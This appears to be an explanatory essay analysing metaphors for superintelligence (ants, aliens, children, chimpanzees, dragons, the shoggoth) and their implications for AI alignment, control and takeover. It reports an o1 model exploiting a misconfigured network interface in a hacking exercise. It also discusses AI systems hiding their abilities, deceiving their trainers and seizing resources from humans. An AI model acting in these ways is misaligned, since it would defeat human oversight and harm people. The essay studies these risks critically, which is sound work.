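# What the ant, alien, child and god metaphors for superintelligence imply for alignment

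## Metaphors for superintelligence and how to test them

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A US executive order of September 2026 uses the term much more broadly, giving the name "Super Intelligence" to everything that federal law already counts as artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

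Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so people who argue about one usually describe it as something more familiar. They say that humans would be ants next to it, or that it would be an alien, our child, a parent to us, or a god. A metaphor has a source, the familiar thing it draws on, and a target, the thing it describes. Saying that AI *is* an alien and saying that it is *like* one both count as metaphors here, because the difference matters little when judging an argument.

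Most of these arguments concern alignment or controllability, which are easy to confuse. Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals and conduct that its makers, or people generally, intend. Controllability means that humans can correct, restrain or switch off an AI, including one that could resist. An aligned AI could still be impossible to switch off, and an AI with terrible goals could be harmless because its off switch works.

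Some of the arguments also concern moral standing. Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A person has moral standing, a hammer does not, and people disagree about whether an ant does.

Many of the arguments rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else). The thesis is only about what is possible, so it could be true even if every superintelligence anyone ever builds turns out to be kind. But if it is true, high intelligence alone is not enough to conclude that a superintelligence will be good.

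### The five metaphors

People use the "child" metaphor in two opposite ways. In one, the AI is the child, and the humans who made and train it have roughly a parent's influence and perhaps a parent's duties. In the other, humans are the child. The summary of *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, a 2023 podcast episode, begins with an orphaned eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it and act as a guardian. A great many people apply, for all sorts of reasons, and the child has no résumés or reference checks to rely on, only a work trial or interview that the child must devise. Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that humanity is in much the same position when it trains very capable AI models, with the models as the applicants.

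The difference matters most for control. Parents start with nearly all the power and lose it slowly, while the eight-year-old never had it and has to pick the right adult on the first try.

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and policy, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written for the Institute for Law & AI in 2023. He sorted them into five themes: the essence of AI (what it is), its operation (how it works), our relation to it, its function (what people use it for) and its impact (mainly side effects). For example, he put "autocomplete on steroids" under operation, "weapon" under function and "societal pollutant" under impact. His list includes three of the five metaphors for superintelligence.

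| Metaphor | The AI's part | The humans' part | Theme in Maas's survey | What it emphasises, according to Maas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | a human | ants | not listed | – |
| Alien | an alien | those who have to deal with it | essence | inhumanity, incomprehensibility, deception |
| AI as child | a child | parents | relation ("our creation") | parental duties; humanity as a good or bad example |
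| AI as parent | a parent or guardian | children | not listed | – |
| God | a god or demon | mortals | essence | a force beyond human understanding or control |

Ants and parents are probably missing from Maas's list because these metaphors describe humans first and the AI only by implication. A search for things that people have called AI will tend to miss a metaphor that calls humans ants. Maas does not present the list as exhaustive.

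*Metaphors for AI*, a Making Science Public blog post reviewing recent academic work, describes another way to sort these metaphors, a scale by Oster, McCaleb and Mishra that runs from tool through system, organism, human and superhuman to mythical. Descriptions higher on the scale express more anxiety about control and accountability. All five metaphors in the table fall in its upper part. The post also notes that scholars of metaphor have barely studied the language of AI safety, including the word "alignment" itself.

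Maas holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. Each metaphor highlights some features of AI and obscures others. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* points out in its account of his work that metaphors in his list can therefore contradict each other. For example, "black box" suggests that nobody can find out how a system works, while "organism" suggests that careful observation could reveal it. Judging metaphors only by their suitability makes sense when choosing vocabulary for a regulation, and that choice matters because there is some evidence that metaphors sway readers. It does not work for weighing an argument, because someone who goes from "we would be ants to it" to "so it would destroy us without a thought" is making an inference that could be wrong.

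We can work out what a metaphor for superintelligence commits its user to by asking three questions: where do the AI's goals come from, can humans control it, and do humans, the AI or both have moral standing? Much of the appeal of these metaphors is that they answer several of these questions at once. Calling AI our child suggests that its goals come from its upbringing, that control will fade as it grows, and that parent and child can wrong each other. These are separate claims, and someone could accept the first but reject the other two.

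It is hard to tell whether an AI has moral standing by observing it. In the full interview with Cotra that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published in May 2023, the host, Rob Wiblin, remarked that AI, unlike most tools, might be something we need to care about for its own sake. Cotra found it very plausible that existing systems already deserve a good deal of moral consideration. But she added that their own statements are almost no evidence either way, because developers can train a system to claim or deny having feelings, and some developers do each. So a metaphor that presupposes that an AI has moral standing, or that it has none, assumes something nobody knows.

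### Arguments from analogy and three tests

In an argument from analogy, the source has features F and outcome G, the target also has F, and we therefore expect G in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives essentially this form and stresses that the conclusion does not follow with certainty, even when every premise is true. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. Given these similarities, he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets are inhabited, as the Earth is.

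Such arguments cannot be judged by counting likenesses. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments, since both are reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

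Greater similarity can make an argument from analogy weaker. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because it is colder. But cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

No one has found a general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones, and according to the encyclopedia, no one is likely to. But philosophers have found useful tests, and three of them are enough for metaphors about AI.

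**Does F produce G in the source?** Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, required in 1966 that a causal relation link the known likenesses to the outcome that the argument carries over. Paul Bartha (2010) requires only a clear connection between F and G within the source, which he calls prior association. It may be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. Neither would accept a source in which F and G merely both occur. Bartha's looser version seems right. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that pointed metal attracts the fluid, and guessed in 1749 that it would attract lightning. He knew of no cause that tied the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but he had a strong correlation and proposed an experiment.

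**Does a known disanalogy block the step?** A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that undoes the inference. Hesse held that an analogy fails once somebody shows that the target lacks an essential property of the source. Her example is the old comparison of heat with a flowing fluid, which had to be abandoned because heat turned out not to be conserved, and conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

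The encyclopedia's objection is that what counts as "essential" depends on the argument. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess by analogy that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is a good one, even though rectangles and boxes differ in an obvious and important way. One can test it by checking whether anything the proof for rectangles relies on fails in three dimensions. Bartha generalises this: a disanalogy is critical when it removes whatever connected F to G. Whether the difference between silicon and flesh matters therefore depends entirely on whether flesh helped connect F to G in the source.

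**Would an equally close source give the opposite answer?** According to the encyclopedia, a clearly superior rival analogy can defeat an argument of this kind. An equally good rival leaves the argument supporting neither conclusion until someone can say what distinguishes the two sources, though it does not show that the original conclusion is false. Maas similarly recommends that policymakers ask which other metaphors people could have chosen for the same features of AI.

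It also matters whether a successful analogy is supposed to show that a claim is fairly probable or only that it is worth investigating, since "plausible" can mean either. Joseph Priestley observed in 1769 that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force inside it. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, obeys an inverse square law. The analogy was a very good reason to take the idea seriously, but it was not a measurement. Many arguments about AI go wrong by showing that a claim is worth investigating and then treating it as fairly probable.

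### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

In the same 2023 conversation, Wiblin asked Cotra which analogies for AI she thought worth highlighting. She offered one she had heard on an art podcast, that training an AI is like raising a lion cub, or a baby chimpanzee at home. The animal may be charming, and you may have tried hard to guide it, but "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". She recalled stories of primatologists who took infant chimpanzees into their homes. In her telling, one chimpanzee lived with people for years, walked around the neighbourhood, visited grocery stores and won everyone's affection. Then something frightened it, and it killed the person who had been like a parent to it.

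Cotra thinks a chimpanzee or a lion cub probably understands objects and simple physics much as humans do, but it does not share our impulses. She likewise worries about AI's goals rather than about strange concepts.

We can put the argument in standard form. The chimpanzee grew up among people and behaved well for years (F), and then it killed (G). An AI comes out of human training and behaves well (F), so we should fear that it will kill too (G).

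Stated this way, it fails the first test, because years of good behaviour do not produce violence. If Cotra is right about the animal, the violence comes from impulses it was born with, which a kind upbringing left in place, together with an adult's strength. So F needs rewriting: the creature brings its own motives to its upbringing, the upbringing hides them without removing them, and the creature outgrows its keepers. In a chimpanzee, this F could well lead to G.

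But the second test is now harder to pass. A superintelligence would outgrow its keepers, but its motives would not originate the way a chimpanzee's do. A chimpanzee's impulses come from a long evolutionary history that preceded its keepers, while a neural network has no comparable past before its training. Any motives it has must come from that training, much of which consists of learning from human writing. This is also why some people deny that "alien" is the right word for it.

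This disanalogy rules out the chimpanzee's particular route to disaster, but there may be others. Cotra thinks training itself might instil motives that nobody wanted. She describes it as a black-box search that pushes systems to be creative, to act on their own towards goals and to understand their situation, and says that it "feels much more like breeding or raising" than like writing software. Her argument deserves an answer, but it rests on how training works, and the chimpanzee comparison does not strengthen it.

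The phrase "breeding or raising" also combines two quite different activities. Raising works on a single animal that already has its inherited temperament, while breeding changes that temperament over generations. People have raised chimpanzees in their homes but have not bred them for life there, as they have with dogs.

Barnett (2024) illustrates the third test in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* by asking why Cotra chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have served equally well. A retriever also has a nonhuman mind, grows up in a human household and can bite, but hardly any owners worry about it. In one respect the retriever looks like the closer match, because developers repeatedly adjust a model towards the behaviour they want, which is more like breeding dogs than adopting a wild animal.

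The retriever is no better as a forecast. People have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, so the dog is a hand-picked case. Breeders also had many generations, and could see how each one turned out before breeding the next. And no breeder has ever had to deal with a dog more intelligent than they were, whereas superintelligence is a special problem because it would be more intelligent than us. Barnett thinks neither animal tells us much.

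Still, comparing the two animals is more useful than considering either alone. Both are nonhuman minds that people raised, but they turned out in opposite ways, so that description cannot support a prediction. Apart from strength, they differ in whether selection changed the animal's motives. Researchers can directly investigate the corresponding question about AI, which is whether training changes a system's goals or only how it behaves while someone is checking. Cotra said that analogies are "really leaky" and that the field badly needs empirical tests to tell the possibilities apart, so her view is considerably closer to Barnett's than their choice of animals suggests.

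### Whether to use analogies at all

Barnett's complaint extends well beyond the chimpanzee analogy. He argues that audiences regularly mistake analogies for evidence about how AI will behave, and that speakers often intend this. Listeners come away with a picture of a specific kind of system, although nobody has a credible model of AI that supports it. This can happen even when the speaker doesn't intend it.

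Barnett also thinks that people choose what to compare AI to for the image it evokes. His other main example is the comparison between training and evolution. People who worry about AI often point out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet produced humans who mostly want other things. By analogy, training may select an AI for one goal and produce an AI with another. Barnett asks why they don't compare training to the learning within a single human life, which might suggest a different conclusion. He finds that the same people quickly see the flaws in reassuring comparisons, such as comparing AI to a toaster.

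Barnett allows that the chimpanzee example conveys the logical possibility of misalignment, in which an AI's goals are not the ones its makers intended, but he denies that it makes misalignment plausible. "Plausible" could mean either worth investigating or likely. The example arguably shows that misalignment is worth investigating, because years of good conduct were poor evidence of what the animal would later do. It doesn't support any estimate of how likely misalignment is, so Barnett is right if he means "likely".

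Barnett accepts some uses of analogy. An analogy can explain a new concept, illustrate it with a mental picture, or supply an example from a reference class, which is a set of comparable cases used to work out how often something happens. He thinks the first two kinds may be good for teaching but are generally bad as arguments. The third kind can support an argument if the speaker looks for all the relevant cases, not just the ones that fit. For the chimpanzee analogy, this would mean going through all the species that people have kept or bred and asking how often the animals turned on their keepers, which no one in the exchange attempted.

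Barnett described a future in which AIs enter human society gradually, filling roles that people have designed for them, and called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. In a comment under Barnett's essay, David Manheim questioned the word "straightforward". The extrapolation had no explicit model behind it, only informal judgement, which is full of metaphor, so he called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". A superintelligence does not exist yet, so any forecast about it has to borrow from something that does, and with an open analogy everyone can at least see the argument.

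Manheim has a point, and it applies to Barnett's picture, because a newcomer whom society shapes to take up a place within it resembles a child. (Barnett did say that he was offering the picture for comparison and not as an argument.) If forecasts rest on hidden analogies, the remedy is to bring those analogies into the open and test them like any others. But Manheim's point doesn't show that an open analogy is good evidence, or that all forecasts depend equally on analogy. A claim about what a particular training method does to a particular kind of model can depend very little on comparisons with animals or children, and experiments can show that it is false.

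Another commenter, Chris Leong, argued that most people need something concrete, so giving up analogies would mean giving up on persuading them. Leong suggested that writers instead pair each analogy with a plausible rival, and explain why theirs is better or where between the two they think AI lies. Leong thought the podcast had done this reasonably well, because Wiblin had followed the chimpanzee analogy with the idea that AI is a designed tool, like Google Maps.

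Barnett objected that most intelligent optimists about AI don't think of it as being like Google Maps, and that the comparison had mainly made them look foolish. If he is right, adding the second analogy did not protect listeners from bias. Pairing analogies does so only when the second is one that people on the other side would choose themselves, and it was a critic of the chimpanzee analogy who thought of the retriever.

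## Humans as ants

People use the comparison with ants to make three separate arguments. The argument from indifference is that a superintelligence could destroy us without malice, because we were in its way. The argument about bargaining is that we could not bargain for our survival, because nobody trades with ants. The argument about moral standing is that a mind far above ours might give our interests as little weight as we give an ant's. One of these arguments can be right even if another is wrong. For example, an AI that is indifferent to us might still find us worth employing, and an AI that thought us morally trivial might have no use for anything we own.

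### The anthill in the way

Stephen Hawking gave the best-known statement of the argument from indifference in a Reddit question-and-answer session, reprinted in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). A teacher of AI had complained that the media made Hawking sound afraid of "evil AI". Hawking agreed that this was a misreading and said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if the reservoir will flood an anthill, "too bad for the ants". The same passage appears in his last book, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

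In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Sam Harris acknowledged that we sometimes step over ants on the pavement, but said that when they get in the way of something we want, such as a new building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". Elon Musk used the example of a road in a 2018 documentary, quoted in Fox Business's *Elon Musk: 'god-like' artificial intelligence could rule humanity*: "we don't hate ants, we are just building a road, so goodbye anthill."

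The argument holds only if the AI's goals are unrelated to our welfare, the AI and humans compete for the same resources, and the AI loses nothing it cares about by harming us.

To argue that a superintelligence's goals could be unrelated to ours, Hawking relied on the orthogonality thesis, though not by name. An AI that people design, he said, "can in principle have any drives or goals". The anthill comparison does little to show that unrelated goals are likely. A road builder's goals have nothing to do with ants because ants had no part in forming them. Humans will have had a very large part in forming a superintelligence's goals, since they choose what it learns from and which behaviour to reward. They may do this badly, but how badly depends on the training, which the ant comparison doesn't address.

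Harris made the stronger claim that "the slightest divergence" between a superintelligence's goals and ours could destroy us. His ants don't illustrate that either, because a construction firm's goals differ greatly from an ant colony's. A firm that wanted almost exactly what the ants wanted would presumably build somewhere else.

The case for competition is better. Hawking credited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the point that survival and extra resources help with almost any goal. A very intelligent AI will therefore probably seek both, and may take resources from humans. People often reply that the solar system is enormous, so the AI could leave the Earth alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated what the AI would give up by doing so. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light,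 so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, would be $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he easily could, and an AI might likewise keep the Earth's share of the sunlight.

Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. One added that humans would only be asking to keep something they already have, which is more modest than asking for a gift. Yudkowsky insisted that his comparison had a narrow purpose, which was to show that Arnault would spend $77 on something only if he wanted to. He is right about this. The solar system is so large that sparing us would take only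 a tiny share of its resources, but that matters only to a superintelligence with at least a slight wish to spare us.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes an AI that wants all the sunlight and not just a few gigawatts. His main reason is that persistent AIs are more profitable, so developers will keep building them. He cites OpenAI's o1, which in 2024 attempted a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. o1 was persistent, but an AI can be persistent about a goal that takes very little energy to achieve. Yudkowsky has a more technical argument that partly addresses this. If training leaves an AI with a hundred messy goals, it could probably always serve at least one of them slightly better with more energy, and one such goal is enough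 to make it want all the sunlight.

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds a reason for conflict that doesn't apply to ants, which can't create a rival to the people building a road. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might be a serious rival to the first.

Paul Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a similar estimate, that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its long-run resources. An AI that expanded as fast as possible with no wish to spare us would still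 wreck our habitat. But because the AI would have so little at stake, even a faint preference could determine whether it kills or spares us.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters doubted that a faint preference for human survival would be enough to keep us alive. Suppose the AI would pay a dollar for your survival. Once it starts taking the Earth apart, your air and food will cost more than that. This objection depends on the AI valuing our survival at a fixed sum rather than a share of its vast income.

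Using force might also be risky for an AI. Another commenter argued that people would fight back, that laws and norms protect them, and that an AI that preyed on humans would alarm any other AIs it had to deal with. It would take all these risks for atoms it could find elsewhere. Others replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. The commenter who raised these risks expected society to develop defences alongside the weapons. The two sides disagreed about how suddenly such an AI would arrive, and we can't learn that from the ant metaphor.

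Builders sometimes relocate anthills instead of destroying them, so the anthill story is not reliably true even of ants. According to *Bericht über die im Jahr 2023 durchgeführten Maßnahmen*, by the Bavarian ant protection society Ameisenschutzwarte Landesverband Bayern, people in Bavaria relocated 3,702 colonies of wood ants between 1985 and 2023, including 890 because of road building and 93 because of reservoirs. Musk's own company, Tesla, had to relocate ants when it cleared a forest for a factory in 2020. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) describes a plan to dig the colonies out with shovels and "little diggers". In September 2025, a single nest halted work on a development of 2,500 homes in Berlin until the following spring, as Berlinboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025) reported.

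Builders can spare ants without caring about them. The Berlin developer finds wood ants a nuisance, but he has to wait because other people cared enough about the ants to protect them by law and can make him obey it. A superintelligence might have nobody above it to enforce such a law, in which case any concern for us would have to come from the superintelligence itself.

The protection is also patchy. The Ameisenschutzwarte complains that builders destroy many colonies because planners never recorded them. In one district, about 40% of the 3,800 colonies it mapped have died out, which it blames on extreme heat and a shortage of insects to eat. An AI with a similar degree of concern for humans might move us out of the way of its roads but still allow changes to the climate we depend on.

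### "We don't trade with ants"

An AI that felt nothing for us might still want to trade with us. The usual objection is that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace asks why we don't.

Grace thinks the retort is broadly wrong to suggest that ants have nothing we want, and that we could take it by force if they did. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, carry glue into cracks, look for smoke inside walls and chase other insects off crops. We can get almost none of this by force, because killing the ants would get us only their dirt and a few crumbs.

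Grace also estimated what the ants' labour would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace allows $5, in case the ants want more than subsistence. If a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. The estimate is rough, but sweeping floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over humans.

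According to Grace, we miss out on trade with ants because we cannot communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want done or that we would pay for it. Both sides would gain even from a deal in which the ants left our houses and we put a plate of honey in the garden. AI systems can communicate with us, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply.

Grace argues that trade needs very few concepts, so it might be possible even with a superintelligence whose thoughts are far above ours. Even "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful to an ant. She admits that ants may lack more than language, because an ant may not have the memory or stable identity to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. This difference between ants and humans helps her case, since humans can remember promises and follow instructions for an unfamiliar job.

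Honeybees are a harder case for Grace. Beekeepers can't talk to bees, but they house them, feed them and take their honey, because what bees do anyway is useful to us. So something like trade requires usefulness but not communication, and usefulness is the weak point in Grace's reply. Ants can do many things that we can't, and we don't know how to build a robot as small and capable, but a superintelligence could presumably build something better than a human for any job. Grace concedes that AI will probably overtake us at everything eventually, and wonders whether it might want to trade with ants for longer than with us. But she expects us to keep some niche uses for a while, and points out that even an unskilled creature can be worth talking to if it will move out of the way when asked.

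### Comparative advantage and its limit

Economists have a well-known answer to the worry that an AI would be better than us at everything. According to the law of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is more productive at every task. It is enough that their relative costs differ. Suppose that an AI and a human can each spend an hour writing code or making pots:

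| | Units of code per hour | Pots per hour | Code given up per pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Both gain if the human makes pots and sells them to the AI at any price between 2 and 10 units of code per pot. At a price of 6, the human makes half a pot in an hour and earns 3 units of code, when they could have written only 1 in that time. The AI pays 3 units for the half pot, when making it would have meant writing 5 fewer. Each is 2 units better off, even though the AI is 200 times better at pots and 1,000 times better at code.

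The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with the AI taking what the human lives on. The human's half a pot an hour is worth at most 5 units of code to the AI, which can write that much in 18 seconds. Suppose the land, food and energy that keep the human alive for an hour could instead run another copy of the AI for 30 seconds. That copy would write about 8 units, so the AI would lose by keeping the human alive, even if the human worked around the clock for nothing. If the AI has to pay the price of 6, it gains only 2 units an hour from the trade, so taking the resources is better for it if they can run a copy for a little over 7 seconds.

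Property rights could save the human. If the human owns the land and the AI respects that ownership, the human can turn down an offer of 8 units and go on living there. But comparative advantage gives the AI no reason to respect ownership. And if the human rents, the AI can outbid them without breaking any rules.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with horses. Ricardo's law, he writes, does not rule out horses being sent to glue factories once there are cars, because a horse's work is not always worth the hay that keeps it alive. The law assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Soares uses horses too. To the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows, he replies that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile. Yudkowsky's other example is the European settlement of America, where the labour of the Native Americans was not necessarily worth more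 to the settlers than the land. The example is stronger than he makes it, because the two sides traded furs and deerskins for generations and the settlers still took the land.

He compares paying a superintelligence for sunlight to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. For the sale to work, Arnault must value the cookie at more than $77 and have no cheaper way of getting one.

Some commenters thought the essay proved less than its title suggested. It refutes the claim that trade *must* protect us, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would profit more from killing us than from trading with us. One commenter asked why countries trade with each other despite large differences in military power, while humans don't trade with animals. This is a good question because a small country next to a large one is another possible analogy for our position, and such countries often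 do well. But a large country can't cheaply replace its neighbour's population with something more productive, and it usually has other countries to worry about. A superintelligence might face neither constraint. In the example with the pots, the outcome depends on how many seconds of computing a superintelligence could get from the resources that keep a person alive, and nobody knows that number for a real superintelligence.

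### How humans treat animals

The argument about standing gives a reason to expect that a superintelligence won't think we matter, which is a separate question from whether it has any use for us. Humans give animals' interests little weight because animals are much less intelligent than we are. A superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above animals, so it would give our interests little weight.

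*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a test of superintelligence, the Shepherd Test, modeled on how humans treat animals. A shepherd looks after a flock, controls it and sometimes kills some of the animals. The test measures whether an AI can nurture weaker agents, control them, use them for its own ends and morally justify doing so. In the formal version, an AI passes if it scores high on use, control and self-preservation, and its level of care stays between a lower and an upper limit. The researchers also write that an AI that passes would see the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it, which is hard to reconcile with requiring high scores on use and control.

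Bouneffouf and colleagues observe that people often justify how they treat animals by pointing to differences in cognitive complexity, but that may not be why they treat them that way. People treat dogs almost as members of the family and pigs as raw material, although pigs are roughly as clever as dogs. German law protects wood ants, but the Ameisenschutzwarte reports that towns use insecticide on playgrounds to get rid of other ants. Intelligence explains neither difference. Our treatment of an animal seems to depend more on whether we like it, can use it or find it in our way. The first step of the argument is therefore doubtful even for humans, and we can't conclude that a gap in intelligence would by itself make an AI disregard us.

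A more hopeful reply is that human concern for animals has widened. We now have rules for animal experiments, and some people spend their weekends moving anthills. Joe Carlsmith's *Killing the ants* describes a shared house whose residents put off dealing with an infestation because they were reluctant to kill the ants. They discussed how bad a slow-acting poison would be for the colony and whether crushing the ants one by one might be more humane, but they eventually killed them.

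People whose concern extends to ants can therefore still set it aside over a fairly ordinary inconvenience. That concern has also grown alongside industrial farming, and humans now slaughter more than a billion pigs a year. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay had a similar dispute about national parks. One noted that Earth's share of the solar system's planetary mass is probably no larger than parks' share of Earth's land, so an AI as generous as we are might leave us the planet. Others replied that the comparison looks worse if we weight land by economic value, and that people created parks largely for their own pleasure.

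The concern widened among humans, who already had some sympathy to extend. We would need a reason to think that a superintelligence shares whatever made our sympathy spread before expecting the same of it. Its concern also might not take the form we would choose. In Bavaria, for example, the most common reason for moving an ant colony, given in 1,058 of 3,702 cases, is that the ants were bothering residents.

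Whether a superintelligence would be *right* to discount our interests is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether any being can have higher moral standing than a person.

### What the ants imply for alignment

If we would be like ants to a superintelligence, there would be no point in planning to correct it later, because we would have no way to stop it. Everything would depend on the goals the AI had when it first became that powerful. Harris draws this conclusion, saying that "we only have one chance to get the initial conditions right". He wants something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and build the AI in line with our interests. Yudkowsky does not believe anyone knows how to give an AI such goals, and he favours an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

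The ant metaphor assumes, rather than shows, that control is hopeless, because it begins when the digger has already reached the anthill. Before a superintelligence exists, humans can train weaker systems, test them and switch them off. Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence also implies that humans could build one, and ants have no comparable power. How much these advantages help depends on how quickly AI systems improve, and on whether a system that behaves well while it is weak will still do so when it is strong.

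Taken literally, the ant metaphor also rules out alignment, because ants cannot influence a construction firm's goals. Anyone who uses it to argue that we must get the AI's goals right has to drop it at that point, because humans, unlike the ants, create the more powerful agent.

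## AI as an alien

People who compare AI to an alien may mean that an intelligence more capable than ours is on the way, so we should get ready. Or they may mean that an AI's mind is unlike ours, however human it sounds.

### The message from space

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell presented the arrival of superintelligent AI as an exchange of emails. As Henshall retells it in *Stuart Russell*, a profile for *TIME*, a superior alien civilisation warns humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

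Russell helped write an earlier version of this analogy in 2014, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They asked whether, if aliens told us they were coming, we would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here". The four thought we were responding to AI in more or less this way, because hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks.

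AI companies now do such research themselves. Russell told Henshall that "humanity returned to the office" in March 2023, when he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. But he had come to think general-purpose AI was much more likely to arrive before anyone worked out how to make it safe.

If the aliens could do whatever they liked with us once they landed, not knowing what they wanted would be reason enough to prepare. The argument doesn't require them to be hostile, or even strange.

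Unlike an alien fleet on its way to Earth, a superintelligence would be something people build. This makes the case for preparing stronger than it would be for aliens, because developers can examine each AI system before they build the next. The arrival date also isn't fixed, and developers could decide not to build a superintelligence at all.

AI may also differ from an alien fleet by arriving gradually rather than on a particular day. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that a long continuum separates a powerless agent from one that could take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. They expect AI systems to pass through this middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them.

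In an online appendix to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think we will get only one try, compare slow progress in AI to raising dragons that you hope to enslave. They say the pace hardly matters, because once the dragons are mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and his co-authors reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. That is fair, but a slow arrival helps only if the problems show up while the systems are still weak. If a young dragon behaves well because it is small, its behaviour won't tell you much about what it will do when it is grown. So how much a gradual arrival should reassure us depends partly on whether an AI's behaviour reveals its motives.

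The two claims are still logically independent. Yudkowsky once wrote a story in which rather dim five-dimensional aliens run our universe as a simulation and try to teach its inhabitants the word "rock". The inhabitants are ordinary people, only cleverer than us, but they live through a million years in about three hours of the aliens' time. They learn the aliens' science, hide how clever they are, and escape. A reader finds nothing strange in these people, who don't want anyone to switch them off, and yet they are exactly what the aliens should have prepared for. (As a forecast the story is weaker. One critic pointed out that its humans have a whole universe to compute with, while an AI has only the hardware we give it, and that weaker AIs would come first and might give us warning.)

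An octopus, by contrast, has a very strange mind but poses little threat to us. The filmmaker Craig Foster befriended one by diving to visit her every day off South Africa, and Carlsmith notes that Foster had relatively little to fear from her.

### The actress and the shoggoth

Yudkowsky argues that an AI is strange by comparing it to "an unseen actress". In this comparison, the friendly character who answers your questions is a part the AI is playing for now, and he warns that this could backfire as the AI gets smarter.

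The better-known image is a cartoon of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster covered in eyes and tentacles from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face Artificial Intelligence* traces the earliest known version to a Twitter post of 30 December 2022. The drawing shows two shoggoths, according to ADS-L's *Meme in AI*. One is labelled "GPT-3", after the OpenAI language model. The other wears a small smiley-face mask and is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer.

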